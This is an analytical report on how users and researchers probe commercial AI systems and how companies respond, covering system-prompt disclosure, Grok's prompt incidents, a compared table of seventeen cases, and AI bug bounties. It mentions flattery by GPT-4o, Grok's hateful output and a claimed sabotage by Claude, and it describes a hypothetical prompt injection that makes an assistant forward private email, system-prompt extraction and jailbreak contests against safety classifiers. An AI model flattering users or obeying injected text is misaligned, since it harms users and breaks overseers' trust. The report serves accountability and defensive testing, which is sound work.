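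The review mainly covers research done with a model, such as a security tester using a chatbot to sort through scan results, rather than research on the model itself, although one person may do both. Michigan's bill would have developers plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester hired to find weaknesses. Connecticut's law is more precise because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes authorized tests.

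The bills mostly concern disasters, with thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far more harm than any ordinary test would cause. Disclose.io worries that because a company can't filter requests by how many people they would eventually harm, it will restrict the capability itself and refuse honest testers too. It calls this an inference and notes that AI companies refused requests for help with cyberattacks before anyone drafted the bills. It is therefore difficult to attribute any particular refusal to a state law.

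Ordinary terms of service restrict research done with models more directly. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI forbids national security uses without its approval, and they found no link for requesting it. Anthropic forbids most systems that infer people's emotions, which could rule out using Claude in psychological studies unrelated to testing Claude.

### How much research do the rules deter?

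Many researchers believe that these rules have a chilling effect, where people drop lawful and useful work for fear of the consequences. Longpre and colleagues, who give the fullest account, report that some researchers wait for others to go first, share sensitive findings only with close contacts, or study milder problems than they otherwise would. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues. The authors know the field well, but they were campaigning for a safe harbor, and they give no count of abandoned projects.

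Their strongest evidence is that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Their source is an article co-written by one of them, the artist Reid Southen. The suspensions show that the fear has a basis, but they don't show how many people changed their plans because of it.

Davidson and colleagues based their conclusions on the wording of the terms and concede that interviews with affected researchers would help test those conclusions. Cohen told Johnson that people's reluctance to test AI systems creates risk for everyone, but Johnson's article gives no figures for that reluctance. A survey asking researchers which projects they had dropped and why would be stronger evidence, especially if it included people who had left the field.

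Much probing clearly goes ahead despite the rules. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about twenty published studies of weaknesses in AI models, several by members of their own group. Zheng and colleagues recovered text from 41 commercial models and published the results under their own names. But published work can't show which projects people never started. It also comes largely from universities and well-known specialists, who can get legal advice and may find a company willing to restore an account. A student with one account and no lawyer has more to lose and may choose another topic.

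## How companies have responded

Companies' rules let them punish most probing, but in the best-known cases they usually responded in other ways. A company can publish the disputed text, correct the fault, explain it, stay silent or act against the person who found it. xAI did several of these in 2025. It corrected Grok's instructions in February, began publishing them in May and explained another failure in July.

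### Anthropic's prompt archive

When a company publishes its system prompts, probers don't have to extract them. Anthropic published the prompts for three Claude models in August 2024 and promised to post later changes, according to Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems. The EU's code of practice for advanced models asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to the regulator, not the public.

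The archive is most useful for dating a change. In September 2026, Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The new prompt had a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, even if the user pastes in the song one line at a time. Without the archive, a tester would have needed many paired requests to show that Claude had become stricter, and still couldn't have told a new instruction from new training. The archive doesn't show why Anthropic made the change. Willison suspects a connection to a lawsuit over lyrics, because the section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. That is a sensible guess, but the section also came with a new model, and Anthropic could have planned it earlier.

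Anthropic's archive of system prompts has large gaps. *System prompts* states that, for current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison adds that the archive excludes Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Willison also found in April 2026 that it lacks the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

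One passage missing from Fable 5.1's published prompt is Fable 5's instruction to give abusive users one warning before ending the conversation. The 5.1 prompt doesn't mention ending conversations, yet when Willison asked, the model described detailed rules for doing so and attributed them to extra text that Anthropic adds for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it publishes only one version of the prompt. The absence of a rule from the archive therefore doesn't prove that Claude has no such rule.

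Anthropic leaves users free to ask Claude for its system prompt. In its July 2026 post on jailbreak severity, the company put techniques for revealing the prompt out of scope and wrote that "we do not intend to prevent these types of interactions".

Developer interfaces can also contain hidden text. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* includes a test from August 2025 in which GPT-5, used through OpenAI's developer interface, gave the current date even when Willison supplied a system prompt that didn't mention it. Another user recovered a longer hidden text, which Willison thought was probably accurate but couldn't confirm. Testers who compare an app with the developer interface usually assume that only the app has hidden instructions. If both do, they are comparing the model under two different prompts rather than with and without one.

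### xAI corrects a line in Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok who spread the most misinformation there. Grok's visible reasoning referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owned both xAI and X. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. xAI didn't yet publish its prompts, but it let Grok show them to users. Babuschkin took the episode as proof that "the system is working as it should".

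xAI corrected the instructions about as fast as anyone could ask, but its explanation was incomplete. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone, and said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't absorbed xAI's culture. He didn't explain why one employee could change the instructions for every user.

It happened again three months later, when someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For a few hours, Grok's answers to unrelated questions brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. A baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics got one of these answers.

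xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" the next day. Its statement said that the change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, without quoting the instruction. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. The company promised tighter reviews, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and, most usefully for probers, publication of its prompts on GitHub.

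### Did publication help in July 2025?

The first serious test of xAI's published prompts came within two months. Over the 4 July weekend, the company added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that the new lines had caused the problem. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quoted Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, who compared the instruction to turning a dial towards political incorrectness.

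xAI's account, posted by 12 July, blamed different text. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update late on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, meaning that staff removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed. The statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

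Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of those lines doesn't appear in the history of the published prompts. If xAI was right, the published prompts had given outsiders a convincing but wrong explanation, and the actual cause was in text they couldn't see.

Nobody outside xAI could repeat the ablations, so its explanation isn't certain either. According to The Decoder, the revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but now required empirical evidence for them. Keeping the line is consistent with xAI's account, but xAI might also have kept it simply because it liked it. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected that xAI's approach to safety must be part of the explanation, because a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Published prompts aren't enough to test his claim,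 because they don't show how xAI trained the model.

Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. This would keep the copy current, but it would cover only the files xAI had chosen to include, and the July instructions came in through separate code.

Publication was more helpful a few days later. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The Decoder reported Willison's explanation that Grok used Musk's views as a guide because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Willison (2025) noted that by 15 July xAI had given nearly the same explanation and published a new instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". This time users could see the searches, and the published edit let them check what xAI had done about them.

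In the same week, a user reported that the most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, refused to reveal its system prompt. This looked like a retreat from openness because Babuschkin had earlier written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison publicised the report, then added that the cause might be a display bug triggered by formatting marks in the prompt.

### OpenAI explains the goblins

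On 28 April 2026, readers of the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, found a rule that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The ban covered all other creatures too, unless they were clearly relevant to the question. The text was clearly genuine because OpenAI had put the file on GitHub itself, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported, but people wanted to know why a programming tool needed such a rule.

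OpenAI answered the next day in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT had offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy, and during training OpenAI had rewarded answers that suited it. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that reward favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as all the other settings combined:

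(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which answers containing the words become training examples and make the model more likely to use them again. It found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added the rule to Codex as a stopgap.

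This is a good explanation because the evidence could have contradicted it. If the models had merely picked up an internet fashion, OpenAI would have expected the goblins to appear more evenly across personalities. Outsiders can't check the rewards or the traffic figures, but they can test the rule's effect because OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without it. Comparing many answers with and without the rule would show whether GPT-5.5 still had the habit and how well the rule suppressed it, though not where the habit came from.

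The one-day response is also less impressive than it looks. In November 2025, users complained about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone, and OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained this publicly five months later, the day after a WIRED report on the rule, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. The fault was also easy to be open about because it was harmless and rather funny.

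### Grokipedia's unanswered queue

A company's failure to respond is hard to document, because the company can fix a problem without telling anyone or reply privately. The best-documented case involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. A model writes and edits the articles. Readers can suggest corrections, and the model used to accept or reject them, typically within about three minutes.

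DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion also went unreviewed. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. Spam was an unlikely cause, since factual updates made up 97% of submissions and the model had been accepting about three-quarters of them. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April to check whether articles were being edited without public suggestions, and found no changes to the text.

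DiResta and Robertson also found that many edits Grokipedia had once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had broken the links between suggestions and passages. Nine of ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales had switched to rejected, although the article seemed to contain their content. They could tell only because researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved the earlier records.

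The article, published on 5 August, 103 days after the freeze, reports finding no public explanation from xAI. Users had complained on Reddit and X. One frequent contributor wrote that an apparent xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would be fixed. A request to xAI for comment would have strengthened the evidence of the company's silence, but the article doesn't mention one. The evidence that the queue had stopped is excellent, though, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting in it.

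### Warnings and bans

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons in text before it answers. ChatGPT showed users a summary of this reasoning, written by a second model, and hid the original. Some users who tried to find out more received emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warning that they could lose access to the model, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. (Strawberry was the model's code name.)

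OpenAI said it hid the reasoning so it could monitor the model's unfiltered thoughts without showing users anything that broke its safety rules, and to keep an advantage over competitors. The commercial reason makes the warnings harder to defend as a safety measure.

Users disagreed about what triggered the emails. Some blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. Both theories rely on the memories of people who got a warning, with no count of similar messages that didn't lead to one. At least one recipient had done more than ask a question. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said his warning followed a series of jailbreaks he had carried out for research, 80 Level reported. The emails were threats, and neither account describes anyone losing access.

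In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of film stills from very simple requests. The Decoder got similar results with Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings*. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the work red teaming and argued that it showed how easily users could infringe copyright without meaning to. Southen says Midjourney deleted images from his account, banned him and removed him from its Discord group. Film studios later sued Midjourney, and Georgetown Law reports that their complaint contains many similar examples, although nothing there shows that the studios relied on Southen's tests.

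Since then, platforms where probers meet have also imposed sanctions. In December 2025, Reddit closed its ChatGPT jailbreaking community, citing a rule that usually covers interference with normal use of the site. One user complained that the community had no warning (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Some users suspected, without evidence, that Reddit was protecting its data deals with companies like OpenAI. A few weeks later, X's ban on jailbreaking took effect.

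Companies also punish people by mistake. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse". He said he had only used OpenAI's tools to study the software in his own Samsung television. Three days later an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said such blocks were mostly accidental because the boundary is hard to draw. OpenAI restored the account on 3 November and apologised. The researcher wasn't testing OpenAI's systems, but a company that mistakes work on a television for an attack could easily misjudge a test of its own safeguards. People also argued publicly on his behalf, which doesn't happen for most users whose accounts are closed.

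### Seventeen cases compared

The table lists the main cases covered so far. Days are counted from the first public report to the company's first substantive response, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Finding | Strength of evidence | Days to response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's crops favoured white faces (2020) | Weak at first; Twitter's larger test confirmed it | Under 14; about 240 for the larger test | Twitter stopped cropping standard photographs on its phone apps |
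| Bing Chat's "Sydney" prompt (2023) | Strong after Microsoft confirmed it | 5 | Microsoft seemed to block the leak |
| Midjourney copied film stills (2023) | Strong; others got similar images | Unknown | Midjourney banned the artist |
| ChatGPT couldn't write certain names (2024) | Strong for a filter, weak for the motives | A few | "David Mayer" worked again |
| Grok's line on Musk and Trump (February 2025) | Strong; xAI confirmed it | About 1 | xAI removed the line |
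| GPT-4o flattered users (April 2025) | Strong after OpenAI confirmed it | 2 to 3 from release | OpenAI restored the old model |
| Grok raised "white genocide" (May 2025) | Strong; the replies were public | 1 | xAI published its prompts and promised stricter review |
| Grok praised Hitler (July 2025) | Strong for the behaviour, weak for the cause | Same day for a pause; 4 for an explanation | xAI removed the old instructions |
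| Claude's answers got worse (August 2025) | Weak until Anthropic confirmed it | 43 from the first fault to the full account | Anthropic fixed three faults |
| ChatGPT switched models (September 2025) | Strong for the switch, weak for the trigger | 1 | OpenAI later revised the routing |
| Claude's "soul document" (2025) | Fair, then strong after confirmation | About 8 from recovery | Anthropic published a full, updated version |
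| Claude Code got worse (2026) | Weak until Anthropic confirmed it | 50 from the first change to the full account | Anthropic reversed or fixed three changes |
| Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits (2026) | Strong | None after 103 | Nothing by 5 August |
| Codex's rule about goblins (2026) | Strong; OpenAI had published the file | 1 | OpenAI explained the rule and how to remove it |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits (2026) | Strong; Anthropic had disclosed them | 1 | Anthropic made the limits visible |
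| WhatsApp's notes to its chatbot (2026) | Strong; archived pages | 7 to 10 | The notes disappeared from the pages |
| Claude "sabotaged" research (November 2026) | Weak | 4 at most | Nothing known; Anthropic denied it |

Ten of the 17 findings got a response within five days. As with Sydney and Twitter's crops, companies usually responded quickly when they could look up the answer and slowly when they had to measure behaviour. The strength of the evidence mattered less. Anthropic answered the poorly supported sabotage claims within four days, while the careful study of Grokipedia reports that more than three months passed without an explanation.

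These response times can't be taken as typical, because famous cases are a biased sample. A finding often becomes famous because a company responded to it or because reporters pressed for an answer. Suppose users publish 1,000 sound findings in a year and 20 of them reach the press. If companies answer 16 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 980, someone working from news reports would see a response rate of 80%, though the true rate would be 2.6%. Nobody knows the real numbers. The sample also leaves out faults that companies fixed quietly after reading a complaint, so it may understate how often probing leads to a correction.

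### Is this accountability?

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a company must be obliged to explain itself to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, and it may face consequences. Several of these cases come fairly close to meeting that definition. Users found the line about Musk and Trump, and xAI had to defend itself in public and removed the line. Anthropic's customers judged the hidden limits on Fable 5 unacceptable, and the company gave way in a day.

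A company decides whether to answer and how much to say. Babuschkin replied to users on X about the February instruction, but when Czopek asked xAI in July what it was doing about hate speech, the company did not respond. Only a court or a regulator with the right powers could require the company to produce the old instructions or let an outsider rerun its ablations.

Attention also goes to whatever is embarrassing or funny, which may not be what matters most. OpenAI published a detailed investigation of goblins, with percentages, within a day of the press report. A person with a false statement in their Grokipedia biography had a much better reason to want an answer, but a screenshot of a stuck queue is unlikely to attract much attention.

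The users who test AI systems don't represent everyone the systems affect. On Grokipedia, 13 contributors suggested nearly 40,000 edits, 42.6% of all human suggestions. The jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were mostly men. People who don't speak a system's main language, or who use it only because an employer or a public office requires it, are less likely to be in either group. Companies normally don't pay for this testing and can stop using it whenever they like, as Grokipedia's contributors discovered.

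The forum where users report failures may not be independent of the company either. Users exposed Grok's failures largely on X, which had the same owner as Grok and now forbids jailbreaking. A company that can close users' accounts, or the place where they compare findings, shares the power to punish with the users who are supposed to hold it accountable.

Few other checks on AI companies work as fast as probing by users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and about 15 months passed before a judge let the main copyright claims proceed. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions for researchers once every three years. Users got a hidden instruction out of Grok in about a day, without lawyers or a budget. In the week when GPT-4o was flattering users, a slower process would have left about 500 million people with a model that encouraged impulsive decisions.

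There is a strong case for keeping public probing alongside slower checks, but a weak one for relying on it alone. Removing Grok's February instruction within a day didn't prevent the unauthorised change in May, and the reviews that xAI promised in May didn't prevent the failure in July. Users could force attention onto the latest bad answer, but they couldn't inspect how xAI controlled changes to its prompts or require it to control them properly.

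## What bug bounties pay for and what they leave out

Someone who posts a finding on X can't make the company read it. A bug bounty gives the finder a team to write to, a promised reply and sometimes money. In return, the company decides which findings count, how serious they are and usually when the finder may publish.

Bounties are well established in computer security but recent in AI safety. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company already ran a small invitation-only programme that did this.

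In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the published policies of 264 AI companies and found that 96 (36%) gave outsiders no way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a paid bounty. Only 48 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI, and some of those explicitly excluded such flaws.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a tester discovers that text on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's private email to a stranger. Companies tend to treat this kind of prompt injection as a security problem because the attacker is someone other than the user.

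The tester first checks the scope, which lists the products and flaws that qualify for the bounty. A report outside the scope usually earns nothing, however serious the flaw. The rules also restrict how people test. Anthropic's public bounty requires testers to open accounts with a special email address and label their requests, which helps the company confirm their reports. Testers may not touch other people's accounts or do more than they need to prove the flaw, so this tester should use made-up messages and two accounts of their own.

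Staff at the company or the bounty platform then try to reproduce the result and check whether someone has already reported it. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. In public probing, a post becomes believable when a second and third person get the same result. In a bounty, the second finder gets nothing and, because reports are confidential, couldn't have known that someone else had reported the flaw first.

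A finder can also miss out on a bounty because the company is already working on a fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was reworking how Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands. It warned testers that it would probably close new reports about these permission requests as duplicates if the rework was going to fix the problem.

The company then rates the severity, which largely determines the payment, and decides whether to fix the flaw. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in its documentation.

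The last step is permission to publish. OpenAI keeps a public list of confirmed security flaws with their CVE numbers (standard catalogue numbers for software flaws) and credits finders who ask.

### What a good report contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for one flaw per report and a list of details that would suit most companies:

- the type of flaw and its severity
- where it is and how to reproduce it
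- evidence, such as logs, code or screen recordings
- who or what it could harm
- a suggested fix, if the finder has one
- any plans to publish

A bug report about an AI system also needs the date, the model label, the settings, and the number of attempts that failed as well as the number that succeeded. The company can do little with a report that "the assistant leaks email." If the user instead reports that the assistant forwarded the test message 14 times in 20 new conversations on 3 December, staff can check whether they get a similar rate and whether a fix has lowered it.

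Finders have to check their reports themselves. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission, and it may close reports from an automated scanner or an AI model if they are wrong or only theoretical.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harms that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It runs alongside a security bounty that had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or roughly 12 a month. The safety programme has three categories:

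- **Agents.** An attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, or an agent does something else that could plausibly cause material harm. This includes flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** A model's output reveals protected information about its reasoning, or some other flaw exposes company secrets.
- **Accounts and the platform.** Someone gets around controls on bots, evades a ban or manipulates the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust.

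The email example belongs in the first category, which most directly protects users. The other two mainly protect OpenAI, although a banned scammer who regains access can hurt users too. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warning emails to people who tried to find out how its o1 model reasoned. Under the second category, a tester who gets a model to reveal such information can now apply for a reward.

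OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time. This keeps its staff from spending time on flukes, but OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how many times they will try each attack, and a small number of tries gives unreliable results. With ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and being rejected, while one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing.

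The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten falls far short of the threshold, but would hijack about 1,000 agents if 10,000 read the attacker's web page. OpenAI could instead ask for a reliable estimate of the success rate and weigh it against the number of people exposed.

The highest reward in OpenAI's program is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a report must describe a severe problem that recurs consistently and recommend clear steps to fix it. OpenAI keeps discretion over every payment.

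OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

### OpenAI's private biology bounty

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, but in private. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) opened a round for vetted testers to find a single prompt that would get a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first to succeed would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and listed no fixed prize for using several prompts.

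In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the earlier rounds, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication, so a tester couldn't publish the number of failed attempts. OpenAI didn't report in its July announcement whether anyone had won, so the public doesn't know how well the safeguards withstood the testers' attempts.

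### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic splits its reporting among several programmes, and the same finding can be welcome in one and out of scope in another.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Announced reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited round, August 2024 | Selected testers | Universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard | Up to $15,000 |
| Invited round, spring 2025 | Selected testers | The same, for weapons-related subjects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 |
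| Public HackerOne bounty, May 2026 | Almost anyone outside sanctioned countries | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Depends on the flaw |
| Fable 5 cyber programme, July 2026 | Security researchers | Jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks | None named at launch |
| Safety email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety concerns | None named |

Anthropic kept the early rounds small so it could give testers quick feedback. When the spring 2025 round ended, Anthropic (2025) moved its testers to a new round for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons and that people had seen on social media, so they could report one without testing anything themselves.

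The public bounty replaced an unpaid reporting programme that Anthropic (2026) closed to new submissions in May. The bounty's name could mislead a prober, because it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those reports instead, but it gives one address in the bounty's rules and another in its disclosure policy. It still listed the second address in July, so a careful prober might write to both.

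After Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for the model through HackerOne. It had also announced a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication, and its disclosure policy forbids them to reveal even the existence of a flaw before Anthropic has given written notice. The policy sets no deadline for that notice, so a researcher still waiting after six months has no date to cite, though Anthropic may well answer promptly in practice. The public bounty has a similar rule but also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

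### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic has published unusually full results from one public contest, which tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier round in which 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

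Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The contest drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours.

Nobody got through all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline. The other two entrants had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have reported that the system had withstood the challenge. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak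 therefore needs to include the hours and dates of testing. This applies to Anthropic's statement about Fable 5, which it made after more than 1,000 hours of testing.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after spotting an attack.

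Anthropic paid $55,000 in total for the four winning entries, more than it had promised. That averages about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours of testing, but nearly 99% of participants earned nothing. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's chart uses the participant count, 339, as the number who passed the first level too, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it. Hiring testers for the same hours at $100 an hour would have cost $370,000.

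Salia Asanova, a member of the team that found the universal jailbreak, told HackerOne that the contest showed "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts". The return was high for Anthropic, but few participants could have treated the contest as paid work, though they may have enjoyed it or gained a reputation from it.

### Newer results

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at Anthropic, reports bounty results for four later systems. A finding counted as high-risk if one technique got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

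| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers had found that filters checking the question and answer separately could miss a harmful exchange, so Anthropic tried one that reads both together. High-risk findings per attempt fell by about half. The version for everyday use was also far cheaper to run and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

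Cunningham and colleagues call this last version the most robust, but the bounty provides only modest evidence for that. If that version were no stronger than the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as strong as the third system, that chance would be 48%. The participants, questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

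The zero for the third system needs a larger correction, because experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. The bounty attracted people willing to work for a chance at up to $35,000, and its result may not hold for a better-equipped attacker.

Pay on the final version was probably no better than in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Even if the single high-risk finding had earned the full $35,000, which is unlikely because it wasn't universal, they would have averaged about $20 an hour. Anthropic estimated the hours from activity logs, so the total probably leaves out much of the time participants spent thinking or preparing.

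### Four findings tested against the rules

The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules to four kinds of finding that users might make about the companies' products. Neither company has ruled on these examples, and both have enough discretion to decide differently.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt that hides users' legal rights | Probably rejected; an exception is possible | Outside the public bounty; the safety email might accept it |
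| An unannounced switch to another model | Rejected | Rejected |
| A filter that treats two groups differently | Probably rejected; an exception is possible | Outside the public bounty; the safety email might accept it |
| A universal jailbreak | Up to $50,000 in the private biology programme; outside the public one | Paid in invited rounds; otherwise accepted by email, or through HackerOne for cyberattacks on Fable 5 |

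The hidden-rights prompt could reasonably qualify for OpenAI's exception, since deleting one sentence is a specific fix. The finder would still have to show a direct path to harm, which Redact didn't do for WhatsApp's notes. The finder might have a better chance of a reward for reporting the leak than for reporting the rule. If OpenAI regards its prompts as proprietary, a method of exposing one could qualify even if the contents are harmless. Anthropic publishes Claude's main prompts, so it wouldn't pay for such a method either.

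A report of a model switch doesn't qualify for a bug bounty because the company usually intended the switch. OpenAI's platform integrity category covers users who deceive OpenAI, but there is no matching category for a company that doesn't tell users which model is answering. Even an accidental switch, like the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025, doesn't expose anyone's data or break access controls, so a company has little reason to pay a security bounty for it.

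A bounty for finding a biased filter is easier to imagine, since Twitter paid for such findings in 2021. Piao and colleagues found that in 2024 companies added rewards for issues such as bias. But one striking example doesn't prove bias, so a company would need to accept a set of matched pairs as proof, instead of the single working demonstration that security teams expect.

The universal jailbreak could earn its finder far more than the other three, but only if it concerns a subject the bounty covers and the finder has been accepted in advance. The one that reportedly made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks in July 2026 would not have qualified for OpenAI's public safety bounty or its biology programme, so it could have earned a bounty only if OpenAI made an exception or was running another private campaign.

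Other companies draw similar lines. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, compared with 10 of 22 for harmful or insecure output and 1 of 7 for hallucinations. The samples are small, but the companies gave consistent reasons. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Others objected that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security or couldn't be reproduced reliably.

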